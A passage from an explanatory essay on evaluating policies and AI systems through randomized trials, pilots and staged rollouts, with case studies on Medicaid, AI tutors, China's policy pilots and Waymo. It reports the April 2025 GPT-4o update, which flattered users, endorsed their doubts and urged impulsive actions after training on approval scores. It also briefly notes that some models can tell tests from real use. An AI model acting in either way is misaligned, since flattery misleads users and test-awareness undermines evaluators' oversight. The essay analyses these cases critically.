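Before-and-after figures would have misled the bank in the earlier example, because complaints were falling at other banks too. Such figures can also mislead because people tend to seek help at a low point. In 1978 the economist Orley Ashenfelter showed that American workers' earnings dipped shortly before they entered government training. Some of those workers would have recovered without training, so comparing their earnings before and after overstates the programme's effect. Similarly, people who start confiding in a chatbot during a bad week will often feel better a month later, whether or not the chatbot helped.

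Comparing users with non-users over the same period can also mislead, because the two groups may differ in ways that affect the result. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, a gain that would lift an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But pupils who practise every week may be keener on maths, and they might have done just as well without Goblins.

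Random assignment deals with both problems. A coin toss is unrelated to a pupil's motivation, a patient's health or any other trait, including those nobody measured. With enough participants, the two groups therefore start out similar on average, and they live through the same season and economy. If their results later differ by more than chance would explain, the policy caused the difference. An A/B test applies this idea to software by randomly assigning users to one of two versions of a product and comparing the results.

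### By person, by place, or in random order

The simplest design randomly assigns each person separately to one of two groups. It gives the most information for a given number of people, and a software company can do it almost for free. It works less well when the two groups mix, such as when a pupil with an AI tutor explains the answer to a friend without one.

Assigning whole places, as Progresa did with villages, reduces that problem. It also suits AI agents that deal with the same people repeatedly. An agent that handles a company's invoices should probably stay with that company throughout the trial, because suppliers would otherwise deal with two versions at once.

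The disadvantage is that people in one place tend to resemble each other, so each extra person adds less information. To estimate how many individually assigned people would provide the same information, statisticians divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of people in each place and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between places. In a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms, *m* is about 37. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classrooms, the trial provides only as much information as one that assigns fewer than 400 pupils individually.

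In a stepped rollout, everyone eventually gets the policy, but in a random order. For example, a benefits agency might have decided to give all four of its offices an AI agent for processing claims, but be able to install it in only one office a month. It draws lots for the order. The table for this example shows wrong decisions per 1,000 claims, with figures in bold for offices that have the agent.

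| Office | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 | **25** | **27** | **29** | **31** |
| East | 20 | 22 | **27** | **29** | **31** |
| South | 20 | 22 | 24 | **29** | **31** |
| West | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | **31** |

The error rate rose by 11 per 1,000 between January and May, and the agent accounts for three of those extra errors. In February, March and April, the offices with the agent made three more errors per 1,000 than the offices still waiting for it. Errors in the waiting offices were rising by two a month, so the agency would have had the other eight anyway.

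Real offices wouldn't start out identical, so the agency would need more of them and would have to adjust for their earlier error rates. Drawing the order at random also matters, because managers left to choose might begin with their best-run office and make the agent look good. By May every office would have the agent, leaving none for comparison, so this rollout couldn't detect a harm that takes six months to appear. To detect one, the agency could lengthen the gaps between steps or keep one group waiting longer.

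This design suits a release that is going to happen anyway, because it changes only the order in which people get the system. A canary release is already close to this design. If software picks the first 1% of users at random and keeps them on the new version, engineers can compare them with everyone still on the old one. A company that starts with volunteers or its keenest customers loses that comparison.

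*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a small trial that randomly assigned 75 students learning mathematical proofs to get an AI support system early and 78 to get it later. While only the first group had access, its homework scores were about 2.6 points higher than the second group's, after adjustment for earlier work. On a midterm exam without AI, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. Judging by homework alone, the first group would have seemed to be learning more.

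### The Oregon lottery

In 2008 Oregon had far fewer new places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for poor Americans, than people who wanted them. The state drew about 30,000 names by lottery from a waiting list of almost 90,000. Winners could enrol if they applied and met the conditions, which included an income below the poverty line and six months without insurance.

Politicians who wanted to expand Medicaid often argued that it would reduce visits to hospital emergency departments. Hospitals have to treat emergencies even if the patient is uninsured, so uninsured people go there, whereas people with insurance could see an ordinary doctor instead. But insurance also makes an emergency visit cheaper for the patient, which could increase visits. Studies of an earlier expansion in Massachusetts had found that visits either fell or didn't change.

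Taubman, Allen and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Medicaid Increases Emergency-Department Use*, using records from 12 Portland-area hospitals. They followed about 25,000 people from the lottery list for about 18 months. They published their analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't pick the comparison with the most striking result.

Winning the lottery was not the same as having insurance. Many winners never applied or turned out not to qualify, and some losers got Medicaid by another route, so winning raised the chance of coverage by only 24.7 percentage points. The researchers could not just compare insured with uninsured people, because that would have brought self-selection back in. They instead compared all the winners with all the losers, and scaled up the difference. In simplified form:

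effect of insurance = difference between winners and losers ÷ difference in coverage = 0.10 visits ÷ 0.247 ≈ 0.41 visits

This assumes that winning affected emergency visits only by giving people Medicaid. People in the control group averaged 1.02 visits, so insurance raised visits by about 40%. It also raised the share of people who made at least one visit by 7 percentage points, from 34.5%.

The increase came mainly from visits that an ordinary doctor could have handled, which insurance was supposed to move out of the emergency department. In the same experiment, people with Medicaid also reported using more primary care, so they seem to have used more of both. *Effect of Medicaid Coverage on ED Use* (Finkelstein, Taubman and colleagues, 2016) found that the increase persisted over the first two years, which counts against the idea that newly insured people were only catching up on care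 they had put off.

The rise in emergency visits was unintended but not clearly harmful. Medicaid also reduced depression and financial strain, and the extra emergency care cost only about $120 a year per insured person. But a state that had budgeted for savings on emergency care would have seen spending rise instead.

Ordinary comparisons of insured and uninsured people would have misled the state differently. Taubman and colleagues found that these comparisons suggested a much larger rise, because people on Medicaid differ from uninsured people in health and income.

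The researchers would have missed the rise if they had relied on surveys, which found no statistically significant change in how often people said they had been to an emergency department. Hospital records covered a longer period and did not depend on memory. AI developers have a similar advantage with their logs, though these only record what happens inside the product. A developer can see that a user asked about chest pain, but not whether the user then went to hospital.

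### How large the groups must be

The number of people a randomized trial needs depends mostly on how small a difference it has to detect. For an outcome that either happens to a person or doesn't, the approximate size of each group is:

*n* ≈ 16 · *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the average rate across the two groups and *d* is the difference between them. The formula gives the trial 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. It uses 5% significance, so a trial of something with no effect would give a false positive about one time in 20.

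The 16 comes from those two choices. With *n* people in each group, the difference between the groups varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To meet both conditions, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for power. Setting *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives *n* = 2 × 2.8² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², where 2 × 2.8² is about 16.

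Suppose a new version of a chatbot raises the share of users who receive dangerous medical advice in a week from 0.10% to 0.15%. Then *p* is 0.00125 and *d* is 0.0005:

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.00125 × 0.99875 / 0.0005² ≈ 80,000

A trial would need about 80,000 users in each group, or 160,000 in total. Few government pilots could recruit that many people, and Oregon's hospital study had about 25,000. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, it is 0.02% of users. The harm would also be worth finding, because if all 800 million used the new version, it would give dangerous advice to an extra 400,000 people a week.

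Because the formula squares *d*, detecting a difference half as large requires four times as many people. Low take-up also increases the number needed, because it shrinks the difference between the groups. If every winner in Oregon had gained insurance and no loser had, about 770 people in each group would have been enough to detect the 7-point rise in the share who visited an emergency department. But winners were only 24.7 points more likely to be covered, so the difference shrank to 1.7 points and the study needed about 12,000 people in each group, which is roughly what it had.

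Imperfect detection distorts a randomized comparison less than it distorts a simple count of harms. If a monitoring system detects only half of the dangerous answers in both groups, the comparison still shows which version produces more of them, but the trial needs about twice as many users. The comparison can mislead when the monitor works better on one version than the other. For instance, users might be less likely to report bad advice from a more persuasive model.

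Large companies can also detect effects that aren't real. A developer that checks 20 separate measures at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false alarm even if the new version changes nothing. It needs to decide in advance which measures could stop a release, or repeat the test when one of them shows a change.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had more than enough users to detect small differences when it tested its overly flattering April 2025 update to GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's main model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

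OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that caused the problem. Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also made other changes, such as better use of the model's memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score that had kept the model from flattering people.

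Before launch, the new version generally did well in automated tests of its ability and behaviour. In safety tests, OpenAI looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about flattery. The checks OpenAI used to decide on a launch did not include a test for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

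In the A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and measured their thumbs up and thumbs down, which of two side-by-side answers they preferred, and how they used the product. On these measures, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave that result more weight than its testers' unease and launched the new version.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model praised people too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night as a quick fix, and on Monday began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

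Because users were randomly assigned, the test correctly found that people liked the new version more, at least in the short run. The problem was that OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn users' approval and then tested it largely by measuring that approval, so a model that had learned to flatter would pass with a better score. A larger A/B test would have measured the same poorly chosen outcome more precisely.

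A useful test would have included at least one outcome that flattery can't improve. Reviewers could have read a random sample of conversations from each group, without knowing which version had produced them, and scored how often the model endorsed a bad plan. OpenAI could also have asked users a week later whether they regretted acting on its advice. Either would have taken more work than counting clicks, but the random assignment was already in place, and a few thousand conversations would probably have been enough to detect a change this obvious.

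OpenAI has since promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early test phase for users who want to give direct feedback. Those users will have agreed to take part and may describe problems that no metric covers. But they will also be unusually interested in AI, so their reactions are a poor guide to how someone who turns to ChatGPT in distress would react.

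### Three trials of AI tutors

Education researchers have done more than most to test how AI affects people over weeks or months. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Three larger trials reported in 2026 show that this average leaves out a lot.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms. The trial randomly assigned half the classrooms in each school and year group to use the company's Gemini tutor in two lessons a week for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs, and a teacher planned and led each lesson. Teachers in both groups got the same training, so better training could not explain the result. An outside organisation set and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used the tutor.

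Scores in the Gemini classrooms rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classrooms, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.027 to 0.488, which is wide for so many pupils, partly because Google assigned classrooms and not individuals. Pupils with higher earlier maths scores benefited more. On Google's estimates, a pupil who began one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations, although Google says it aims to give the most help to pupils who start behind. An average gain can hide an unintended consequence like this one, and Google found it because it had tested pupils before the trial.

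The tutor ran on a new version of Gemini for the last three weeks of the trial. Google defends this as realistic, since schools would also get updates. That's reasonable for a school deciding whether to use Gemini, but the trial can't show whether the newer model is safer or riskier than the older one.

The Tennessee trial was longer and its result was smaller. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed pupils in remedial maths at 18 middle schools for two years. Year groups were randomly assigned to practise on Khan Academy, an educational website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Being assigned to use them raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what other research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. Pupils mostly ignored the tutor, although it was one click away. The typical pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made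 a mistake.

In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, the control groups also used other maths software at least some of the time. The trial therefore measures the effect of replacing schools' usual remedial lessons with this programme, which is what a school district wants to know, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a higher figure of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. Both figures are legitimate, but a district deciding what to buy should expect something nearer the lower one, because it can't make every pupil take part fully.

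Oreopoulos and Low also kept pupils in the comparison after their maths improved and they left the remedial classes. Dropping them would have removed many of the pupils the programme had helped most, leaving a weaker group to compare with the controls. AI developers could easily make the same mistake by comparing only the users who are still active after a month, since people who had a bad experience may have left.

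The University of Maryland's provost asked for a trial before deciding whether to give an AI study assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran the trial with 2,379 students and 30 instructors, and randomly chose half of the instructors to have the assistant in their classes. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* reports that, where classes in the same course could be compared, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. Recorded participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large among students who were the first in their family to go to university as among the others.

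These effects are surprisingly big given that only about 15% of the students with access ever tried the tool. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that one could dismiss the findings for this reason alone. If the whole loss fell on the 15% who used it, their grades would have to have dropped by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to take an average student almost to the bottom of the class. University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study* reports that the findings held even for students who had access and didn't use the assistant, so the assistant's answers can't have been the direct cause for them.

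Instructors might have changed how they taught once their students had an assistant, though nobody has shown that they did. The result could also be due to chance, because the trial had many students but only 15 instructors in each group, so one or two strict markers could shift it. Instructors also graded their own classes and knew which group they were in. Across all courses, the fall in grades was 0.29, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The Maryland result justifies further investigation, but it is weak evidence that AI tutors make students learn less.

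The university took much the same view. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes the provost, Jennifer King Rice, as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." Maryland has held off releasing the assistant more widely. The pilot was disappointing, but this is how a pilot should work, because the university ran it before the general release and treated unclear findings as enough reason to wait.

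### Emotional reliance on chatbots

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied loneliness and dependence among 981 people who used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of using ChatGPT (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to a more engaging one) with three kinds of conversation (personal, practical or on any subject the person liked).

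The first version of the paper reported some differences between these groups, including an apparent benefit from voice that faded with heavy use. A revised version reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions. But people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, whichever group they were in.

This second finding attracted a lot of attention, but random assignment doesn't support it. The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonely, or people who are becoming lonely may talk to ChatGPT more. Both could well be true. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether any of them would have been better off without one.

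A developer could test this fairly easily using the logic of the Oregon lottery. It could offer a random half of its users a daily reminder to take a break, check that the reminder reduces their use, and survey both halves on loneliness some months later. If the reminder affects people only through the time they spend with the chatbot, dividing the difference in loneliness by the difference in use gives the effect of that time on loneliness. The trial would have to be large because most people ignore reminders, but this is easier for a company with hundreds of millions of users than for a university.

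### Consent and withholding

The Sierra Leone trial had approval from a national ethics committee, and the researchers obtained consent from parents, teachers and children. Companies usually run A/B tests under their general terms of service, without asking users about each test. This is fine for the colour of a button but harder to defend when the test might affect someone's mental state. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts 689,003 users saw, to find out whether emotions spread through the network. When researchers published the results in 2014, many users were angry that nobody had asked them, and the journal's editor added a note of concern about consent.

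The anger is understandable, but people often direct it at the test rather than the release. Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found that people often thought it less acceptable to compare two policies in a randomized experiment than to impose either one on everybody. OpenAI's A/B test exposed a small number of users to the April update. The general release then exposed the rest, with no more consent and much less chance of learning anything. If a new version is risky enough to need consent in a trial, releasing it to everyone at once needs an even stronger justification.

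A reasonable rule would be to ask for specific consent when a test could plausibly harm someone or deliberately targets their emotions, and to rely on general terms for minor changes. Asking for consent can weaken the evidence, because people who agree may differ from those who don't. Consent also can't cover everyone an AI agent deals with, such as a shop that receives the agent's mistaken orders without having agreed to take part in a test.

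The opposite objection is that a control group loses something good. When strong evidence already shows that a policy works, a trial with an untreated group is hard to justify. But Oregon could not insure all its applicants, and a lottery was arguably fairer than serving whoever applied first. A stepped rollout is also easier to defend when an agency or company can't serve everyone on the first day. And a new AI system may turn out to be worse than what people already have, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did, so the users who didn't get it during its A/B test were better off.

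### Whether anyone uses the results

*Trying It Out*, a 2003 review of the British government's use of pilots by a panel led by the social researcher Roger Jowell, found that ministers often committed themselves to a national programme before the pilot's results were in. The panel recommended that a pilot, once started, should run its course. It also wanted ministers to treat a pilot that exposes a bad policy as a success, because it has saved them from a larger failure.

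Ministers have reasons to hurry, since they may have promised the policy at an election and a good evaluation can take longer than they stay in the job. The panel distinguished pilots that test whether a policy works from pilots that test how best to deliver it. When the decision is already final, it is more honest to test delivery than to pretend to test whether the policy works.

Governments may also ignore a result when they are under no time pressure. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2023), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied 30 US cities that had run 73 randomized trials of "nudges", small changes to letters and messages meant to influence what people do. The cities adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence apparently made little difference. Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, lists adoption rates of 25% where the estimated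 effect was negative, 25% where it was positive but could have been chance, and 30% where it was positive and statistically significant. These figures are rough because there were only 73 trials.

The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city already sent. A city could keep the new wording by sending the letter again the next year, but someone had to add a new message to its routine. The pattern also held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so money was probably not the reason. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the pattern to inertia. They also found that both academics and practitioners had overestimated how often cities would act on the evidence.

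AI companies are likely to have this problem unevenly. An A/B test takes place inside an existing product, so adopting the winner takes almost no effort. OpenAI, for example, adopted the new GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Acting on evidence of a slower harm usually requires something new, such as an extra test that can block a launch. In April 2025 OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of how it decided whether to release a model.

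## Why results from a pilot may not hold at full scale

A randomized pilot can show fairly precisely what a policy did for the people who took part, but the policy may affect everyone else differently. The pilot sites may be unusually capable, or a different organisation may run the full-scale version. People may start to compete with each other once the policy covers many of them. With AI, thousands of identical systems may also fail at the same time.

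### Strong sites and extra effort

Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried many policies in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally. Wang and Yang (2021), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, identified 633 such trials in 19,812 official documents. The National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates national policy, says test sites should be fairly representative of the country. To check whether they were, Wang and Yang compared economic output per head in test sites and non-participating places in the year before each trial.

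In 80.7% of the trials, the test sites were richer on average. Random selection would have produced about 50% or less. For example, the government first tried carbon trading in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Chongqing and two provinces, all among the most developed parts of China.

Career incentives explain some of the bias towards richer sites. Local leaders who took part in a successful trial were 22% more likely to be promoted, so ambitious ones had a reason to volunteer. Patronage also mattered. A ministry gave a province 29% more trials after someone who had worked there became minister. Wang and Yang estimate that incentives of this kind account for nearly half of the bias.

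Local governments also tried harder during a trial. Wang and Yang compared a county's spending in the policy area being tested, such as farming, with its other spending and with other counties' spending in the same policy area. Each trial raised spending in its own policy area by about 5%. Counties that adopted a policy when it went national made no such increase. The tr ​ials therefore measured the combined effect of the policy and extra money that most of the country would not receive.

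During a trial, some counties received unexpected revenue from land sales. The central government did not fully allow for these windfalls, which made national adoption significantly more likely even though they had nothing to do with the policy's merits. After adoption, the places most like the test sites gained the most.

Choosing strong sites can still make sense. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) points out that the central government usually sets the aim and leaves the details to the test sites, so capable officials may work out a method that others can copy. This justifies developing a policy at strong sites, but not using their results to predict its average effect elsewhere. The explanation also doesn't fit all of the evidence. Complicated policies should need capable officials most, but Wang and Yang found that site selection was slightly more skewed for simple policies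 than for those involving several ministries.

As in policy pilots, strong partners can make an AI system's benefits look larger, and its harms smaller, than they will be for most users. Large companies in Project Glasswing, such as Apple, have security teams that can check and repair a reported software flaw. A charity with one part-time technician might get the same list of flaws from the same model and be unable to deal with it. Vetted partners like Apple can also catch a system's mistakes before anyone is harmed.

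Developers also make extra efforts during a pilot. They can keep their best engineers on call for a closely watched launch, and firms in the FCA's AI Live Testing get technical help that later users of similar systems may not. A model's behaviour may also change once the test is over, since Bengio and colleagues report that some models can tell tests from real use.

AI pilots closely resemble China's policy pilots, except that Chinese ministries were supposed to choose typical places, while AI developers often choose unusual partners to limit misuse. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the partners' results to predict what will happen when the public uses the system.

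### When someone else runs the programme

Kenya had a shortage of teachers in 2009, and the government planned to hire more on temporary contracts. Earlier trials, mostly small, had found that such teachers improved pupils' learning at low cost. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the government could get the same result.

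Researchers randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. The first group got no extra teacher. In the second, the charity World Vision managed the recruitment of one contract teacher per school. In the third, the Ministry of Education managed it, on the same contract terms. The trial ran for 17 months.

Under the charity, test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. Under the government, they rose by 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A gap this large appears only after adjusting for the schools' earlier test scores. Without the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and neither was statistically significant. Adjusting is sensible with so few schools, because the groups can differ by chance at the start, but the result's dependence on it makes the evidence weaker than the headline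 result suggests.

Differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Teachers in the government's schools waited longer for their pay, and the schools received fewer monitoring visits, but only the late pay was associated with smaller gains in test scores.

Politics seems to have mattered too. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry came under outside pressure and hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that the dispute made teachers in the government's schools doubt that keeping their jobs depended on how well they taught. If so, the trial's results reflect an effect of scale as well as a change of operator, since a national campaign over only 64 teachers would have been unlikely.

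The government might have succeeded with a different design. It got its best results in schools where it hired the teacher centrally, paid the higher of two salaries and trained the school's management committee to oversee the teacher. Scores there rose by 0.53 standard deviations, although only four schools had this combination. The national programme left out the training. In the eight trial schools that most resembled the national programme, the new teachers produced no detectable gain.

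Research on nudges appears at first to show a similar pattern. *RCTs to scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials published in academic journals with every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that run such trials for government. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

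DellaVigna and Linos, however, attribute about 70% of that gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, rather than to who ran the trials. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and a small trial can produce a statistically significant result only if its estimate is large. Suppose a quarter of people normally take up an offer, and a trial has 400 people in each group. The difference between the groups must then be at least about 6 percentage points to be significant. If the true effect is 1.4 points, every significant positive result will overstate it at least fourfold.

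Most of the remaining gap reflects differences between the nudges themselves. DellaVigna and Linos's 2020 working paper gives the example of speaking to someone in person or sending a letter, and suggests that limits on what a government office can do probably influenced that choice. It also found that academics' involvement did not explain the gap. Working within a bureaucracy reduced the nudge units' effects, but by much less than the full difference between 8.7 and 1.4.

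Both studies have counterparts in AI. Suppose a developer's own engineers set up a customer-service agent for three companies, write its instructions and read every failed conversation the next morning. The agent works well, and 500 other companies buy it. Using the same model doesn't guarantee the same results, just as using the same contracts didn't in the two groups of Kenyan schools. Each company decides what the agent may do without approval, who reads its alerts, and how soon somebody fixes an error. A company where nobody reads the alerts can't rely on the pilot's low rate of harm.

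The comparison is close when businesses install a model in their own products, and much weaker when the developer runs the service throughout, as Waymo does with its cars. World Vision worked in only a small fraction of Kenya's districts and could not have supervised teachers across the whole country. A developer, by contrast, can build the same logging and alerts into every copy of an agent at little extra cost, though it can't make customers act on them.

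Selective publication is at least as likely in AI as in academic journals, because a company that sells a system can choose which pilots to advertise. It can run ten pilots with modest or uncertain results and still produce one impressive case study from them. The nudge units' figure was more reliable because it covered all their trials, including the disappointing ones. A developer could do the same by listing every pilot before it starts and reporting how each ended.

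### When one person's gain is another's loss

If a job counsellor helps someone get a job, another applicant may have lost it. An ordinary randomized trial can then overstate the benefit of counselling, because the person hired raises the average outcome in the counselled group and the person who lost the job may lower the average in the control group.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a trial in France designed to separate the two effects. The programme was for people under 30 with at least two years of higher education who had been out of work for more than six months. Private agencies gave them intensive help with applications and interviews. Each agency caseworker had about 30 clients, compared with 120 per caseworker in the public service.

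In slides presented in 2012, Crépon and colleagues describe sorting 235 local employment areas into 47 groups of five similar areas. Within each group, they randomly assigned one area to each of five levels of counselling, offered to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose which individuals in each area would be offered it. Job seekers in the areas with no counselling formed a "super control group", whom the programme could hardly have harmed.

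Let *Y*₁(*s*) be the share of counselled people who find work in areas where *s*% of job seekers are offered counselling, and let *Y*₀(*s*) be the share among the others in those areas. Then:

apparent gain = *Y*₁(*s*) − *Y*₀(*s*)

displacement = *Y*₀(*s*) − *Y*₀(0)

real gain for counselled people = *Y*₁(*s*) − *Y*₀(0) = apparent gain + displacement

An ordinary trial can measure only the apparent gain. According to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials of policy, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to be employed than others in the same area. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have long-term work than job seekers in areas without the programme. Subtracting that loss leaves a real gain of about 0.4 points.

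The effect was small partly because only 35% of those offered counselling enrolled. The apparent gain didn't last, and Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit. Displacement was worse where jobs were scarce and where the job seekers competed mainly with other educated workers. The trial could also have missed some losses, because it did not include older or less educated applicants, who may also have lost jobs to those who were counselled.

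AI agents could cause the same problem whenever their users compete for something scarce. Suppose 1,000 people want one of 100 medical appointments. Without AI, each has a 10% chance. A company then gives ten of them an agent that checks for free appointments all day, and five of them get one. The other 990 compete for the remaining 95 appointments, so their chance falls to 9.6%. The pilot shows a gain of about 40 percentage points, even though the number of appointments hasn't changed.

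The table shows what happens as more people get the agent, assuming it finds slots for half its users until the slots run out.

| People with the agent | Their chance of an appointment | Everyone else's chance | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10% | – |
| 10 | 50% | 9.6% | 40 points |
| 100 | 50% | 5.6% | 44 points |
| 200 | 50% | 0% | 50 points |
| 1,000 | 10% | – | no one left to compare |

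With 200 users the agent looks even better than it did in the pilot, because the people without it now get nothing. When all 1,000 have it, each is back to a 10% chance, so there is no gain. A/B test results would have supported expanding at every step. They would also have missed the added load on the clinic's booking system, which now has to handle constant checks from 1,000 agents.

An agent that applies for jobs would be very close to the French case, but many other uses are different. An agent that helps one family understand its lease doesn't leave any other family understanding theirs less. An appointments agent could also create a real benefit by filling slots that would otherwise go unused when patients cancel at short notice. Some spillovers are good. When a Glasswing partner repairs a program, everyone who uses it is safer. Before a trial, a developer should ask whether its users'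 success depends on beating someone else. If it does, comparing users with non-users will probably be misleading, however many people take part.

### When many copies fail together

Public policy offers little evidence about identical copies failing together. The best evidence comes from driverless cars.

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the company introduced these checks out of caution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

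According to Waymo's filing to California's regulator (2026), 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal, staff fell behind, and some cars waited at the dark junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area that day. This count overstates the problem, since it includes stops caused by ordinary traffic jams and other things, and in over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 unlit traffic signals that day, so a record of individual crossings would have looked good, but the trouble came from too many cars needing help from the same people at once.

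This can happen even when each car rarely needs help. Suppose each of the 829 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. If the cars are independent, about eight need help at once, and the number hardly ever exceeds 25. If they all depend on a single cause, nobody needs help in 99 minutes out of 100, and then all 829 do. The average is the same in both cases. For *n* cars that each need help with probability *p*, the standard deviation, which measures how widely the number varies, is:

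independent cars: √(*n* · *p*(1 − *p*)) ≈ 3

one shared cause: *n* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ≈ 82

A real fleet lies somewhere in between. A pilot that records only how often each car requests help can't show where, and a pilot with ten cars can't produce more than ten requests at once.

The surge affected the emergency services as well. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once. According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had caused the slow answers on that line too. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that hundreds of cars could freeze in an earthquake or a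 fire.

Some robotaxis were also blocking others, and clearing them might require moving particular cars first, according to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School. This may be difficult for remote staff who treat each car as a separate case. Stopping and requesting help is usually the cautious choice when a single car meets a situation it can't handle, but dozens of cars doing so on the same streets can trap a fire engine.

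Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes address the cause of the December failure, but on 4 July 2026 a different event, San Francisco's fireworks, stalled the cars again. More than 30 got stuck in the event's only parking area, and others stopped in traffic lanes and held up shuttle buses. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) quotes the mayor's letter to the state: "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough." He wants companies to prove before deployment that their cars can cope with large crowds and changed traffic patterns. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup games.

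The mayor has the better argument. Waymo's injury rate is low, but it measures a different risk. In its January filing, Waymo also argued that a company with on-road experience should not have to make a new formal statement to the regulator when it expands its service. The power cut is a reason to doubt that experience with a smaller fleet is enough, because Waymo's checks had worked until the fleet became too large for them.

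Other AI agents could fail in the same way if they share both a model and a small group of human supervisors. Suppose a company's payment agents refer anything unusual to a person, perhaps one payment in 200 on a normal day. If a supplier changes the format of all its invoices overnight, every agent may refer every invoice the next morning. Staff would then have to let a long queue build up or approve payments without reading them. Software agents can act much faster than cars, and one model may serve thousands of companies, so the surge could be larger and involve unrelated firms.

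### Bringing the pilot closer to the final release

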